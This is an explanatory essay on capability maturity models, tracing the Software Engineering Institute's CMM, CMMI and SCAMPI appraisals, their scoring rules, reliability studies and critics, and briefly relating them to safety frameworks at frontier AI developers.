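# Capability maturity models, from software engineering to responsible AI governance

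## What a capability maturity model measures

A capability maturity model grades an organization's working practices on a short scale of levels, usually five. The grade rises as people in the organization define, follow, measure and improve those practices. The best known example is the Capability Maturity Model for software, or CMM, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed from 1986 so that the US government could judge its software contractors. Researchers and practitioners have since proposed hundreds more for fields from digital government to knowledge management, according to *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?* (Pöppelbuß and Röglinger, 2011). Companies and standards bodies now publish them for AI. The theory behind them all is that an organization in control of its processes gets better and more predictable results.

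A hypothetical team of fifteen writes billing software for hospitals. It promised its last release for 1 May and shipped in October. The product worked, mostly because two senior engineers who know the undocumented design spent the summer repairing it. When the schedule slipped, the manager dropped the code reviews and half the testing. Nobody knows whether the next release will take six months or sixteen, and one of the two engineers has a job offer from another company.

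*Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) describes many software organizations where projects ran badly late and cost double their budget. Managers cut reviews and testing when time ran short, and success came "through the heroic efforts of a dedicated team". Organizations at Level 1, the bottom of the CMM, often deliver products that work, but they can repeat a success only if the same people are available for the next project.

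An appraisal is a structured examination in which a trained team compares an organization's practices with a model. In an appraisal against the CMM, the questions for the hospital team would come first from the goals of Level 2, the lowest level that an organization has to earn. In ordinary language they run roughly like this:

- When a hospital asks for a change, who decides whether it goes in, and do the plans and the design change to match?
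- Where did the delivery date come from? Did anyone write down an estimate of the work, and did the people who had to do the work agree to it?
- Who compares progress with the plan, and what happens when the two diverge?
- If another firm writes part of the software, how did the team choose that firm, and who tracks what it delivers?
- Does anyone check objectively that the team follows its own rules, and do disputes that the project cannot settle reach senior management?
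- Can the team identify the version that each hospital runs, and what changed since the one before?

Each question belongs to a key process area, the CMM's term for a cluster of related practices with stated goals. The reasons for these practices are practical. For example, Paulk and colleagues argue that estimates made without a documented procedure "may vary wildly" because the estimators' different assumptions stay hidden.

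None of the questions is about whether the two engineers are good at their jobs or whether anyone on the team understands hospital billing. Paulk and colleagues acknowledge that the CMM leaves out expertise in particular applications, the choice of technology, and how to hire and keep competent people, all of which they call crucial to a project's success. A rating covers only some of the reasons projects succeed, mainly those that can remain after someone resigns.

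### Process capability and model capability

Paulk and colleagues build the CMM on four terms. A *process* is the set of activities, methods and practices that people use to develop and maintain software. The hospital team has a process even if nobody has written it down, and working late nights is part of it. *Process capability* is the range of results to expect from following a process. The hospital team's range is "somewhere between six and sixteen months", which is poor capability. *Process performance* is what a project actually achieves, such as the October release. *Maturity* is the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective".

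If maturity includes effectiveness, as it does above, the claim that mature organizations get better results is partly true by definition. Testing it requires a measure of results from outside the appraisal.

If an organization runs ten projects of the same size, all due on 1 May, the theory predicts three changes as the organization matures. The average delivery date should move closer to 1 May, the spread of dates around that average should narrow, and the due date should become earlier because people spend less time redoing work. A single project can still fall short of what the organization usually manages, for example when the staff have to learn a radically new technology.

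In writing about AI, "capability" nearly always means *model capability*, or what a model can do, such as write software or answer questions about virology. The shared word can wrongly suggest that a model's capability reflects the capability of the process that produced it. A company can train a very able model by an improvised process that nobody could repeat, or a mediocre one by a tightly controlled process. Greater process capability is supposed to mean fewer surprises, while greater model capability can make a surprise more damaging.

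### What a rating is for

People use the same rating for diagnosis, for planning improvements, and as a signal to outsiders. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger divide the uses slightly differently, into descriptive, prescriptive and comparative, and count reporting a level to outsiders as descriptive.

For diagnosis, a list of the process areas where the hospital team falls short is more useful than its Level 1 rating. The list also serves as a plan, because the CMM puts the process areas in order and the missing areas at the next level come first. Paulk and colleagues defend this order. They argue that a team adopting good engineering procedures before it has its schedule under control will abandon them when the schedule slips, as the hospital team did with its reviews. They add that the CMM does not prescribe how to improve, a gap that seems to be common among maturity models. *Maturity models in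 business process management*, a review of ten models from that field, found them adequate for description but of limited help to an organization that wants to know which level to aim for.

A maturity rating can also serve as a signal to outsiders. A hospital choosing between two suppliers cannot see how either works internally, so it compares their ratings, and a regulator might do the same. This requires comparable ratings. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger leave comparability out of their design principles because it depends on public specifications, wide adoption, benchmark data and independent assessors, which are largely outside a model designer's control. Breitruck, in *Outpacing the Competition*, still finds comparatively few digital maturity models that support benchmarking across organizations.

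The uses also conflict. Paulk and colleagues describe two kinds of appraisal. An organization conducts an assessment to improve itself, and the mood is open and the aim is to identify problems. A buyer conducts an evaluation to choose a contractor, and this is closer to an audit and relies on documented evidence. They warn that training for one does not prepare a team for the other, though they think the results should still be comparable. An engineer who admits that testing stopped in July helps her employer in an assessment but may lose it the contract in an evaluation.

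### An order without distances

Paulk and colleagues call the CMM's levels an ordinal scale, which ranks things without measuring the distance between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show the order of the runners but not whether the winner led by a second or an hour.

The steps between CMM levels are unequal. Paulk and colleagues expected the move from Level 1 to Level 2 to take several years in some organizations and each later step to take about two. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) counts 20 goals at Level 2, 17 at Level 3, 6 at Level 4 and 9 at Level 5. An organization at Level 4 is not twice as mature as one at Level 2, and "half a level" of progress has no fixed meaning.

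Maturity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them, so a comparison of averages can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose company A has one division at Level 1 and another at Level 5, while company B has divisions at Levels 3 and 4. A averages 3 and B averages 3.5, so B looks better. If the same five levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order is unchanged, but A averages 8.5 and B averages 6, so A looks better. Anyone who averages levels assumes equal distances between them, usually without arguing for it.

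The CMM avoids the problem with a minimum rule, under which an organization reaches a level only when it satisfies every process area that the level requires. The weakest area therefore sets the rating, and renumbering the levels cannot change which company ranks higher. The drawback is that a single failure hides whatever the organization does well, although an averaging rule can hide the failure itself behind strength in another area.

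### Reliability and validity

How much weight a rating deserves also depends on whether two sets of assessors would agree on it, whether it measures what it is meant to measure, and whether it predicts results.

Agreement is a matter of *reliability*, the extent to which repeated measurement gives the same answer. Khaled El Emam, then at Canada's National Research Council, and Dennis Goldenson of the Software Engineering Institute reviewed the evidence in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (1999). In the studies they describe, the assessors split into two groups, sat through the same interviews and read the same documents. Each group then rated every process separately, on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", before the two met to settle on a joint rating. Counting how often the groups match is too generous, since they would match sometimes by luck.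 The usual correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one hypothetical example from the review, the groups agree on 38.4 per cent of ratings. Based on how often each group awards each grade, the estimated chance agreement is 27.3 per cent. Kappa is then 0.111 / 0.727, or about 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Agreement was much higher in real assessments. Under a draft of ISO/IEC 15504, an international standard that rates each process separately, a quarter of the processes had a kappa of 0.44 or less and a quarter had one above 0.78. A benchmark that medical researchers use for doctors' diagnoses counts anything below 0.40 as poor, so agreement on most of these processes was respectable.

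That finding is limited because both groups had the same evidence. Two teams that arrived in different months, interviewed different people and sampled different projects could diverge further, and El Emam and Goldenson caution that the studies concern the reliability of ratings, not of whole assessments. Researchers also surveyed 26 people at a 1996 meeting of experienced assessors, and 24 said that the lead assessor's experience and competence strongly influence reliability.

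A reliable score can still be wrong, as in El Emam and Goldenson's example of a fuel gauge that always reads five litres too high. *Validity* is the extent to which a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. It is hard to establish for maturity because assessors can't observe maturity directly and have to infer it from the process areas. Jung and Goldenson examined the results of 676 CMM appraisals from January 2000 to April 2002 to see whether the process areas reflected one underlying quality. They found three groups of process areas, one for Level 2, one for Level 3, and one for Levels 4 and 5 combined. Ratings within each group were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (the usual index of consistency) above the 0.9 that statisticians recommend when important decisions depend on a score. This suggests that the appraisals measured something systematic, but that a single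 number from 1 to 5 combines at least three qualities. The data also gave little reason to treat the top two levels as separate kinds of achievement.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts the outcome it is meant to stand for, such as fewer defects or on-time delivery. El Emam and Birk call the link between higher process capability and better project performance a basic premise of the ISO/IEC 15504 scale. El Emam and Goldenson split this premise into two parts, that the model's practices are good ones and that the rating accurately reflects how far the organization follows them. If a study finds no link between ratings and results, either part could be false, and the study alone will not show which.

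Success stories are weak evidence because organizations that tried to improve and failed rarely publish the fact, and organizations with immature processes seldom keep the defect and effort records that a study would need. El Emam and Goldenson put more trust in studies that compare many projects or organizations, though missing records are a problem for these too.

### From software projects to frontier AI

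A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Several have published a *safety framework*, a policy on how the company identifies, assesses and limits *catastrophic risk*. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large or irreversible harm, such as a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help or a loss of human control over AI systems. Since a safety framework describes a process, an outsider can ask much the same questions about it as an appraiser would ask the hospital team. These include who takes the measurements, who can overrule them, and whether staff still follow the document when a release date is close.

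Several groups now score frontier developers on questions of this kind. It is not yet settled whether such a score is evidence that a company can manage catastrophic risk, or only that its paperwork is in order. Paulk and colleagues described a milder version of this problem in 1993. They wrote that unprecedented systems lower process capability because new technology makes results more variable, although mature practices still help people find problems earlier. Each new frontier model is to some degree an unprecedented system. A buyer of billing software can also compare a supplier's rating with its past deliveries, but no frontier developer has had enough catastrophes or near misses to check a rating against.

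## 1979–1993: From a quality grid to the Capability Maturity Model

The CMM's developers also had few results to check it against, and they took much of their theory from manufacturing. In the 1930s the American engineer Walter Shewhart set out statistical principles for controlling the quality of manufactured goods. W. Edwards Deming and Joseph Juran developed them, and Japanese industry widely adopted Deming's version in the 1950s and 1960s. Watts Humphrey, who led the SEI's early work on software processes after a long career at IBM, thought the same principles applied to programming.

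The central idea is statistical control. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) explains that a process is under statistical control if people who repeat the work in roughly the same way get approximately the same result. After that, only a change to the process itself will give consistently better results. Shewhart's method for making such changes is a four-step cycle: plan a change, try it, check the results and act on them. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) calls this cycle the foundation of process improvement work. But the cycle does not define stages of progress, so a manager cannot use it to judge how far along an organization is.

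### Crosby's grid and the IBM assessments

The stages came from Philip Crosby, an American writer on quality management. His book *Quality Is Free* (1979) contains a "quality management maturity grid" with five stages called uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. Each row of the grid covers one aspect of management, such as managers' attitude to quality or the way the company handles problems, and a manager picks the description in each row that best fits the company. Crosby's stage names refer to what managers understand, whereas the later software levels refer to how people work.

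In the early 1980s IBM began to assess the technical capabilities of its development laboratories. Humphrey ran the company's software quality and process group, and two of his staff, Ron Radice and Jack Harding, designed the assessments. The group then combined the assessments with Crosby's framework, and Radice and his colleagues published the result in 1985. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, Humphrey recalls that the first laboratory did not want to be assessed until his team promised to keep the findings private. Once it agreed, he says, the assessment had a marvellous effect on the staff.

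He also recalls that a repeat assessment at IBM's Kingston laboratory, which looked at a different set of projects, gave worse results than the original. The laboratory may have declined, or the second set of projects may have been weaker. Paulk and colleagues later gave the choice of projects as one reason two appraisals of what looks like the same organization can disagree.

### Seventeen late contracts

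The US Department of Defense set up the SEI in December 1984 to improve the software it bought. By 1986 the Air Force was dissatisfied with the institute and sent it a list of ten tasks, the most important of which was helping to choose software contractors. That November the SEI began work with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does technical work for the government.

MITRE and the Air Force showed Humphrey a review of 17 major software contracts. The contracts were planned to take 28 months on average and ran an average of 20 months over. None finished on time, and one four-year project took seven years. Humphrey asked how the reviewers had picked the 17, and they said these were all of their large systems. He answered that they did not have a selection problem, because every contractor was failing and no method of choosing among them could find a good one. He proposed that they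 look instead for the characteristics of people who do good software work.

The 17 contracts could not supply those characteristics because they included no successes to compare with the failures. Humphrey says he wanted to include a question only if there was evidence linking the practice to good performance. This proved "a pretty tough test because no one really had much". He recalls that the only real evidence was what he had seen himself, above all on OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system of the 1960s. These are one participant's memories from decades later, and Humphrey's 1992 report also credits an Air Force evaluation method and many reviews by experienced practitioners. Still, much of the original list seems to have come from what worked at IBM.

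Humphrey sorted the practices into five levels, an idea he says came to him in an airport. The Air Force had asked for a way to tell contractors apart, but in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, he calls the result a "motivational framework" and says it was never meant to measure an organization. He wanted people to think about how they worked, and he thought it was a mistake to make the model more precise.

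### The framework and questionnaire of 1987

Humphrey published the five levels in June 1987 as initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimized. He wrote that he chose them to match the phases through which real software organizations had improved, and to make each level reachable from the one below. After preliminary tests on some 35 projects in ten organizations, he said that the model reasonably represented their condition, but he gave no figures. He suggested identifying organizations at the initial level by watching them in a crisis. If the staff abandon their procedures and go back to coding and testing, the organization is probably at that level, whatever its manuals contain.

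In September the SEI and MITRE turned the framework into a test. *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987) lists 101 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 85 concern organization and process, and 16 concern tools and produce a separate grade for technology. To reach Level 2, a project needs a "yes" to at least 80 per cent of the Level 2 questions and at least 90 per cent of those marked with asterisks as more important. For Level 3, the same percentages apply to the Level 2 and Level 3 questions combined, and so on for higher levels. An assessment team visits the contractor to ask for evidence, then averages the projects' levels to get a level for the organization. Humphrey and colleagues acknowledge that they set the percentages arbitrarily, to promote consistency.

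Under this scoring rule, a project can answer "no" to six of the 33 Level 2 questions and still pass, as long as at most one of the six is among the 12 questions with asterisks. One question without an asterisk asks whether there is a mechanism for making sure that subcontractors follow a disciplined process, so a contractor with no such mechanism can still pass.

### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1991) complain in *Capability Maturity Model for Software* that people too often mistook the questionnaire, which was meant as an introduction to the subject, for the model itself. Their report, version 1.0 of the CMM, spells out the practices behind the questions. Humphrey recalls a meeting during its development at which people from the defence industry nearly rioted because the SEI had not consulted them. The SEI then put its most outspoken critics on a steering committee.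 Humphrey stopped attending the meetings because everyone treated any idea he suggested as a decision.

About 200 software professionals discussed version 1.0 at a workshop in April 1992, and version 1.1 followed in February 1993. *The Impact of Evolving the Capability Maturity Model to Version 1.1* (Paulk and Garcia, 1994) describes the new version as a minor revision for consistency and clarity.

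At least one small change affects what the model claims. In 1991 Paulk and colleagues wrote that the CMM rests on the premise that maturity indicates capability. In 1993 they left that sentence out of the matching passage and defined maturity as including effectiveness, which makes the premise partly true by definition.

### How version 1.1 fits together

Each level above the first has its own key process areas, 18 in all. The table's third column gives Paulk and colleagues' words for an organization's process capability at each level.

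| Level | Name | Process capability | Key process areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Unpredictable | None |
| 2 | Repeatable | Disciplined | Requirements management (agreeing with the customer on what to build); software project planning; software project tracking and oversight; software subcontract management (choosing and checking other firms); software quality assurance (checking that staff follow the rules); software configuration management (controlling versions and changes) |
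| 3 | Defined | Standard and consistent | Organization process focus (making a group responsible for the process); organization process definition (writing down the standard process); training program; integrated software management (adapting the standard to each project); software product engineering (the technical work); intergroup coordination; peer reviews |
| 4 | Managed | Predictable | Quantitative process management; software quality management |
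| 5 | Optimizing | Continuously improving | Defect prevention; technology change management; process change management |

Level 2 is about managing individual projects, and its six key process areas correspond to the six questions for the hospital team. Two projects in the same company may work quite differently, as long as both follow company policy. At Level 3, the company writes down one standard process for both engineering and management, and each project adapts it as needed. A permanent group maintains the standard process, and the company trains people for their roles. The key process areas first cover the technical work of designing, coding and testing at Level 3, although every software organization has to do this work.

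At Level 4 the company sets numerical goals for quality and collects measurements from all its projects in a shared database. At Level 5 it uses those measurements to change the process, by tracing defects to their causes and trying out new technology on a small scale before adopting it.

Every key process area has between two and four goals, which makes 52 in total. Beneath the goals are the key practices, the policies, procedures and activities that contribute most to achieving them. Paulk and colleagues group these under five headings, which they call common features:

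- *Commitment to perform* covers company policy and the backing of senior managers.
- *Ability to perform* covers resources, organizational structure and training.
- *Activities performed* covers the plans, the procedures and the work itself.
- *Measurement and analysis* covers measurements that show whether the activities are effective.
- *Verifying implementation* covers reviews and audits that check whether people follow the process.

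One goal of software project planning, a key process area at Level 2, is that the project documents its estimates, such as those behind a delivery date, for use in planning and tracking. One activity that serves this goal is estimating the size of the software by a written procedure. The detailed description adds that the procedure should use historical data and record the assumptions, and that someone should review the estimates. A company may reach the goal in another way, because the practices set out what to do and leave the method open.

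Only *activities performed* describes the work itself. The other four features are meant to keep the work going after the people who introduced it leave. Humphrey's account of an early SEI assessment, at an Air Force software unit at Gunter in Alabama, shows why this matters. The colonel in charge had a closet full of earlier studies, the latest of which would have cost $13 million to carry out, but he acted on the SEI's findings, and the Air Force promoted him to general. His successor had no stake in the plan. Humphrey recalled that six or seven commanders passed through over the next five or six years without acting on it, until one ordered her staff to do so.

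### One failed goal out of 37

Suppose a company contracts out part of its software to another firm. It chose the firm carefully, agreed on commitments with it and stays in regular contact, but nobody checks what the firm delivers against what it promised. The company meets all the other goals of Levels 2 and 3.

The company meets 36 of the 37 goals at Levels 2 and 3, or 97 per cent, but the minimum rule still places it at Level 1. The goal it misses, tracking the subcontractor's results, is one of the four goals of software subcontract management, and a company satisfies a key process area only by meeting every goal. It therefore misses Level 2, and with it Level 3. It receives the same rating as a company with no plans, no version control and no quality checks.

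The 1987 questionnaire would have rated the same company at Level 3. Levels 2 and 3 have 65 questions between them, so even if the company had to answer "no" to the one about subcontractors, it would score 98 per cent. Its practices are the same in both cases, so the two-level difference comes entirely from the change of scoring rule. Under the minimum rule, the company would rise from Level 1 to Level 3 as soon as it began to track its subcontractor.

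There is a case for the strict version, since a neglected subcontractor can hold up an entire product and good peer reviews elsewhere will not bring the missing part any sooner. It is harder to believe that all 20 Level 2 goals are that critical, and Paulk and colleagues do not argue the point goal by goal. They defend the key process areas by citing years of experience in software engineering and appraisals.

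Applying the rule also takes professional judgment, because an appraisal team has to decide whether a company has met each goal. The team starts from the answers to a questionnaire, visits the site, interviews staff and reads documents. It may accept unusual practices if it records its reasons, and a weakness counts against a key process area only if it interferes with a goal. The team then draws up a profile showing which key process areas the company satisfies, so the profile of the company in the example would show its single gap.

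### Why maturity should improve results

Paulk and colleagues predict that results will move closer to target, vary less and then improve, and they offer two mechanisms for these changes. One is the removal of rework, the effort spent correcting earlier mistakes. Rework is hard to foresee, so it makes results vary, and it also takes time and money. Reviews that find defects early therefore make a project more predictable and cheaper.

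The other mechanism is how much managers can see. At Level 1 a project is a black box that takes in requirements and eventually produces a product. Paulk and colleagues cite the old programmers' joke that a project is 90 per cent complete 90 per cent of the time. At Level 2 the box becomes a row of smaller boxes, and managers can check the work as it passes from one to the next. At Level 3 they can see the tasks inside each box, so they can prepare for a risk before it becomes a problem. At Level 4 they can measure progress, and at Level 5 they can also estimate what a change to the process would do. A mature organization may therefore recognize a doomed project early and cancel it.

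Paulk and colleagues attribute the gains at Level 2 to more realistic plans, so those gains are ambiguous evidence for the theory. If the hospital billing team had promised October instead of May, it would have delivered on time without working any faster or better. That would have helped the hospital, which has to plan around the release, but better punctuality alone is not evidence of better engineering.

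### Special and common causes

Levels 4 and 5 use a distinction from statistical quality control. A *common cause* of variation is part of the process and affects everything it produces. A *special cause* is a particular circumstance that disturbs the process from outside its normal range.

Suppose that reviewers at a company find 20 defects per thousand lines of code in an average module, with a standard deviation of 3. By a convention that goes back to Shewhart, the company treats anything within three standard deviations of the average, here from 11 to 29, as ordinary variation. Modules with rates of 17 and 23 need no explanation, and a manager who praises one author and questions the other is reacting to noise. A module with a rate of 41 probably has an unusual cause, perhaps an author new to the programming language, and is worth investigating.

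At Level 4, a company finds and corrects special causes. This keeps the process stable, but the average stays at 20 because those defects come from the way the whole company works. Juran called this kind of waste chronic, meaning that the planners built it into the process. Only changing the process will reduce it, and companies do this at Level 5. If the company brings the average down to 16, it calculates new limits around 16 and starts again.

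Humphrey gave an example of such a change in 1987. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, people need one to four hours to find and fix a bug by inspecting the code, but 15 to 20 hours to do it by testing. A company with its own figures could move effort from testing to inspection and check whether the hours per bug fell. He admitted that little published data supported these numbers.

### Skipping levels

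Paulk and colleagues call skipping levels counterproductive. They make a separate argument for each of the higher levels, in addition to their point about engineering practices that a team drops under deadline pressure. An organization that starts measuring before it has a common process collects numbers that mean different things on different projects. Humphrey had shown that the measured productivity of programmers can vary by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on what people count as a line of code and whose hours they include.

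The argument about Level 5 concerns noise. An organization that changes its process before it has narrowed the variation cannot tell whether the change worked, and decisions "can degenerate into religious wars". A standard approximation for comparing two averages shows the size of the problem:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, δ is the improvement the company hopes to detect, and n is the number of modules it has to examine both before and after the change to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. The company in the example has a standard deviation of 3 and hopes to cut the average from 20 to 16, so δ is 4 and it needs about 9 modules each time. If its standard deviation were 12, it would need about 144 each time, so a company with an erratic process could improve but be unable to examine enough modules to show it.

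This is a good reason to control variation before judging a process change by its numbers, but it does not show that the 18 key process areas have to come in this particular order. Paulk and colleagues allow some flexibility. They say that an organization at Level 1 or 2 may benefit from peer reviews, which belong to Level 3, or from trying out new technology, which belongs to Level 5. They often advise organizations at Level 1 to set up a process group, another feature of Level 3. But they say such practices cannot reach their full potential without the lower levels in place. They also write that organizations that attempt Level 4 without Level 3 are usually unsuccessful, a strong claim given how few organizations had come close to Level 4.

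### Limits that the designers stated

Paulk and colleagues call Levels 4 and 5 "relatively unknown territory for the software industry". They found too few examples to draw general conclusions, so they defined these levels by analogy with other industries and from the few software cases they had. *From Anarchy to Optimizing* mentions one early case, the IBM group that wrote the space shuttle's in-flight software. Assessors placed the group at Level 5, but it had one customer and an extraordinary need for reliability, so it may not be a good guide to ordinary software companies. Paulk and colleagues also point out a weakness in the analogy with other industries. A factory makes the same thing repeatedly, whereas most software work is design. Numerical limits from past work are less informative when each new piece is different.

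The second limit concerns size. Version 1.1 describes the normal practice of an organization that does large projects under government contract, and Paulk and colleagues say that others must interpret it with judgment. Humphrey recalls that people kept asking how a very small organization could use the CMM and that nobody knew the answer. In 1987 he wanted the process group to be 1 or 2 per cent of the development staff, and he doubted that a group of fewer than about four people could be effective. A group of four would therefore require a staff of 200 to 400, and the hospital team has fifteen people.

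The third limit is that unprecedented systems lower process capability. Humphrey thought Level 2 organizations were especially vulnerable because their strength comes from having done similar work before. He gave the example of a group that has experience writing compilers, which translate code so that computers can run it. If the group then has to write a control program, its past schedules are no longer much use for planning, and past success may have convinced the staff that they have mastered software in general. He wrote in 1992 that process cannot eliminate technological surprises, though it can often soften their effects or help people anticipate them.

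Humphrey also warned in 1987 against using process data to compare projects or individuals. He argued that few people give reliable information about their own performance when a manager will use it to judge them, and he likened the problem to the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. He was writing about measurements inside a company, but the same reasoning applies to evaluations that help decide contracts.

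## 1987–2026: Ratings as a condition of contracts, and the move to CMMI

The SEI called an appraisal a *software process assessment* when a company held it to improve itself and a *software capability evaluation* when a buyer held it to judge a bidder. Paulk and colleagues count the staff's enthusiasm for the improvement plan among the most valuable outcomes of an assessment. A buyer could also use an evaluation to set the fees on an existing contract. Evaluators sometimes had to judge on incomplete information because companies could withhold documents for proprietary or security reasons.

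Until the full CMM appeared in 1991, buyers had little besides the questionnaire and a brief description of the levels, which is probably one reason so many people mistook the questionnaire for the model. The questionnaire also produced a numerical score. A project could reach Level 2 with six "no" answers but not with seven, so one disputed answer could decide the rating. Contractors could improve the result without improving the work, for example by coaching staff, offering unsuitable sample projects or giving deliberately vague answers.

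### Early critics and the SEI's replies

In the July 1991 issue of *IEEE Software*, Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan argued that the grading system used in capability evaluations was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging an organization. In a later retrospective, *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 2009), they called 85 yes-or-no answers an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a company from bidding on federal contracts.

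Humphrey and Curtis (1991) replied for the SEI in the same issue with *Comments on 'a critical look'*. They said the critics had misunderstood the method, because the SEI told evaluators not to base their recommendations on maturity grades. Evaluators were supposed to compare the bidders' strengths and weaknesses and judge the risk of hiring each one. The reply fairly describes how the SEI meant the method to work, but the SEI could instruct only the evaluators, and many government contracts came to require a rating.

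Bill Curtis, who had helped write the CMM, recalls in *A Mature View of the CMM* that executives in the early 1990s repeated the slogan "Level 5 by 1995!", then scaled it back to Level 2 or 3 as the date approached. He thought that programmes pursuing levels in this way taught people to answer "yes" to specific questions. When the assessors returned, the company and its improvement team wanted the next level more than they wanted to find problems, so the assessment became an audit with canned answers. Curtis was defending the CMM when he wrote this, so his account is strong evidence that the problem was real.

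He was replying to James Bach, a software tester and process specialist at Borland, which sold software for personal computers. Bach (1994), in *The Immaturity of CMM*, calls the pursuit of ratings "level envy" and argues that it is built into any model with levels. He also thought that making procedures official could produce two processes, a simplified one for show and a richer one that staff followed in secret. An appraiser could then find the official process in good order without seeing the one staff used.

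Curtis blamed the way companies used the model. He pointed out that they could show progress one key process area at a time, without waiting to reach a new level. That is true of a company that only wants to improve, but a company that needs Level 3 to bid gets no credit from the buyer for satisfying most of the Level 3 areas.

Bach and Curtis both discussed IBM's work on the troubled Advanced Automation Project for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A member of a government audit team had told Bach that IBM scored high for maturity, and Bach took this as evidence against the ratings. Curtis noted that IBM officials had admitted in the business press to circumventing many of their standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. Both accounts could be right, since IBM's rating may have described its usual way of working accurately and still been a poor guide to this project.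 Humphrey had suggested watching whether staff keep to their procedures in a crisis, but a buyer who evaluates bidders before awarding a contract cannot see how they will behave once the project is in trouble.

Bach also objected that the success stories included no comparison with other ways of improving. Curtis would have liked a controlled experiment but joked that few companies had volunteered for the control group.

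The critics softened somewhat. In a 1999 postscript, Bach accepted the CMM as a useful list of issues but still rejected it as a philosophy of engineering. Bollinger and McGowan concluded in 2009 that CMMI was the best available set of necessary, but not sufficient, conditions for truly important software. Their conclusion is a reasonable case for a minimum standard, but it gives a buyer much less reason to prefer a Level 5 bidder to a Level 3 bidder.

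### Why the models merged

By the late 1990s there were maturity models for testing, requirements, maintenance, systems engineering and people management, among others listed by El Emam and Goldenson. A company that built aircraft might need one model for its programmers and another for the systems engineers who fitted the software to the hardware. InformIT's *Introduction to CMMI* calls the result "stovepipes", departments that each improved their own work but not how they worked together.

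The Office of the Secretary of Defense and the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body, sponsored a project to combine the models into Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), first released in 2000. Royce, an executive at Rational Software, welcomed the new approach in *CMM vs. CMMI*. He had always supported the spirit of the CMM but thought people had misused and misinterpreted it too often.

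CMMI kept five levels but renamed some of them. Level 2 became "managed", and Level 4, which had been called "managed" in the CMM, became "quantitatively managed". A supplier that called itself a managed organization could therefore be at Level 2 or Level 4, depending on which model it meant.

Until 2018, CMMI came in two forms with the same practices. The *staged representation* worked like the CMM and gave the whole organization a maturity level from 1 to 5. The *continuous representation* gave each process area its own capability level, from 0 to 3 in the later versions. A company whose main problem was late subcontractors could raise its supplier management to capability level 3 and leave other areas at their existing levels.

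The continuous form suits diagnosis because it shows the profile that a single level leaves out. A buyer with ten bids will usually find the staged form easier to use, because maturity levels can always be ranked, while two suppliers' profiles may have no obvious order if one is better at planning and the other at testing.

### How an appraisal team reaches a rating

The SEI also replaced its separate methods for assessment and evaluation with a family of appraisals called SCAMPI, the Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement. SCAMPI had three classes, which differed mainly in how much evidence the appraisal team had to collect.

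| Class | Typical use | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Showing customers an official result | Documents and interviews, with full coverage of the model's practices in scope | Maturity or capability levels |
| B | Finding gaps, often before a Class A appraisal | Documents and interviews, with less coverage | Findings without a level |
| C | A quick look at plans or new procedures | Documents or interviews | Findings without a level |

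Class B and C appraisals preserved the older, diagnostic use. A 2007 article in CrossTalk, a defence software engineering journal, describes how the 309th Software Maintenance Group used a Class B appraisal to find further improvements, teach key staff about good practices and win their support. Because no maturity level depended on the result, staff had less reason to hide problems.

A Class A team looked for two kinds of evidence. *Artifacts* are things the work leaves behind, such as a dated estimate or the minutes of a review. *Affirmations* are statements from the people who do the work. For each practice and each sampled project, the team decided whether the project had implemented the practice fully, largely, partially or not at all. It then combined the projects' results, judged whether the organization met each goal, and applied the minimum rule.

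The team did not look at every project. Under the last version of SCAMPI, it first sorted projects into subgroups by features that might change how people worked, such as location or type of customer. It then calculated a minimum sample for each subgroup:

projects to sample = (number of subgroups × projects in this subgroup) / total projects

Suppose a company has 20 projects, 16 in Pittsburgh and 4 in Bangalore, and location is the only feature that matters. The formula gives 2 × 16 / 20 = 1.6 for Pittsburgh and 2 × 4 / 20 = 0.4 for Bangalore. The team rounds these to 2 and 1, so the company's rating depends mainly on 3 of its 20 projects. Three projects may be enough if all 20 follow the same process, but the appraisal also has to establish whether they do.

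The choice of those three projects matters as much as their number, because a company has good reason to put its best projects forward. The current CMMI method reduces the company's control by selecting the sample at random. It replaced the Class A appraisal with a *benchmark appraisal*, whose result lasts three years. A smaller *sustainment appraisal* can then extend the rating by two years. While the rating is valid, the company may take on new kinds of work or lose the people who ran the process, but buyers still see the old level.

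The SEI had transferred CMMI to a new CMMI Institute at Carnegie Mellon by January 2013. ISACA, a professional association that began in computer auditing, bought the institute in March 2016. In 2018, version 2.0 merged the two representations and combined the separate models for development, services and acquisition. In April 2023, version 3.0 added data management, people management and remote work. As the scope widened, buyers could learn less from a rating alone, because they also had to know which kinds of work the appraisal covered.

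### Process ratings and percentages under ISO/IEC 15504

The international standard ISO/IEC 15504 grew out of the SPICE project (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination), which tried to bring together the many competing methods. The standard was widely used even as a draft. El Emam and Goldenson cite an estimate of about 1,250 assessments between September 1996 and June 1998, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 916 to 1,895. ISO began replacing it with the ISO/IEC 33000 family in 2015, but the rating method stayed much the same.

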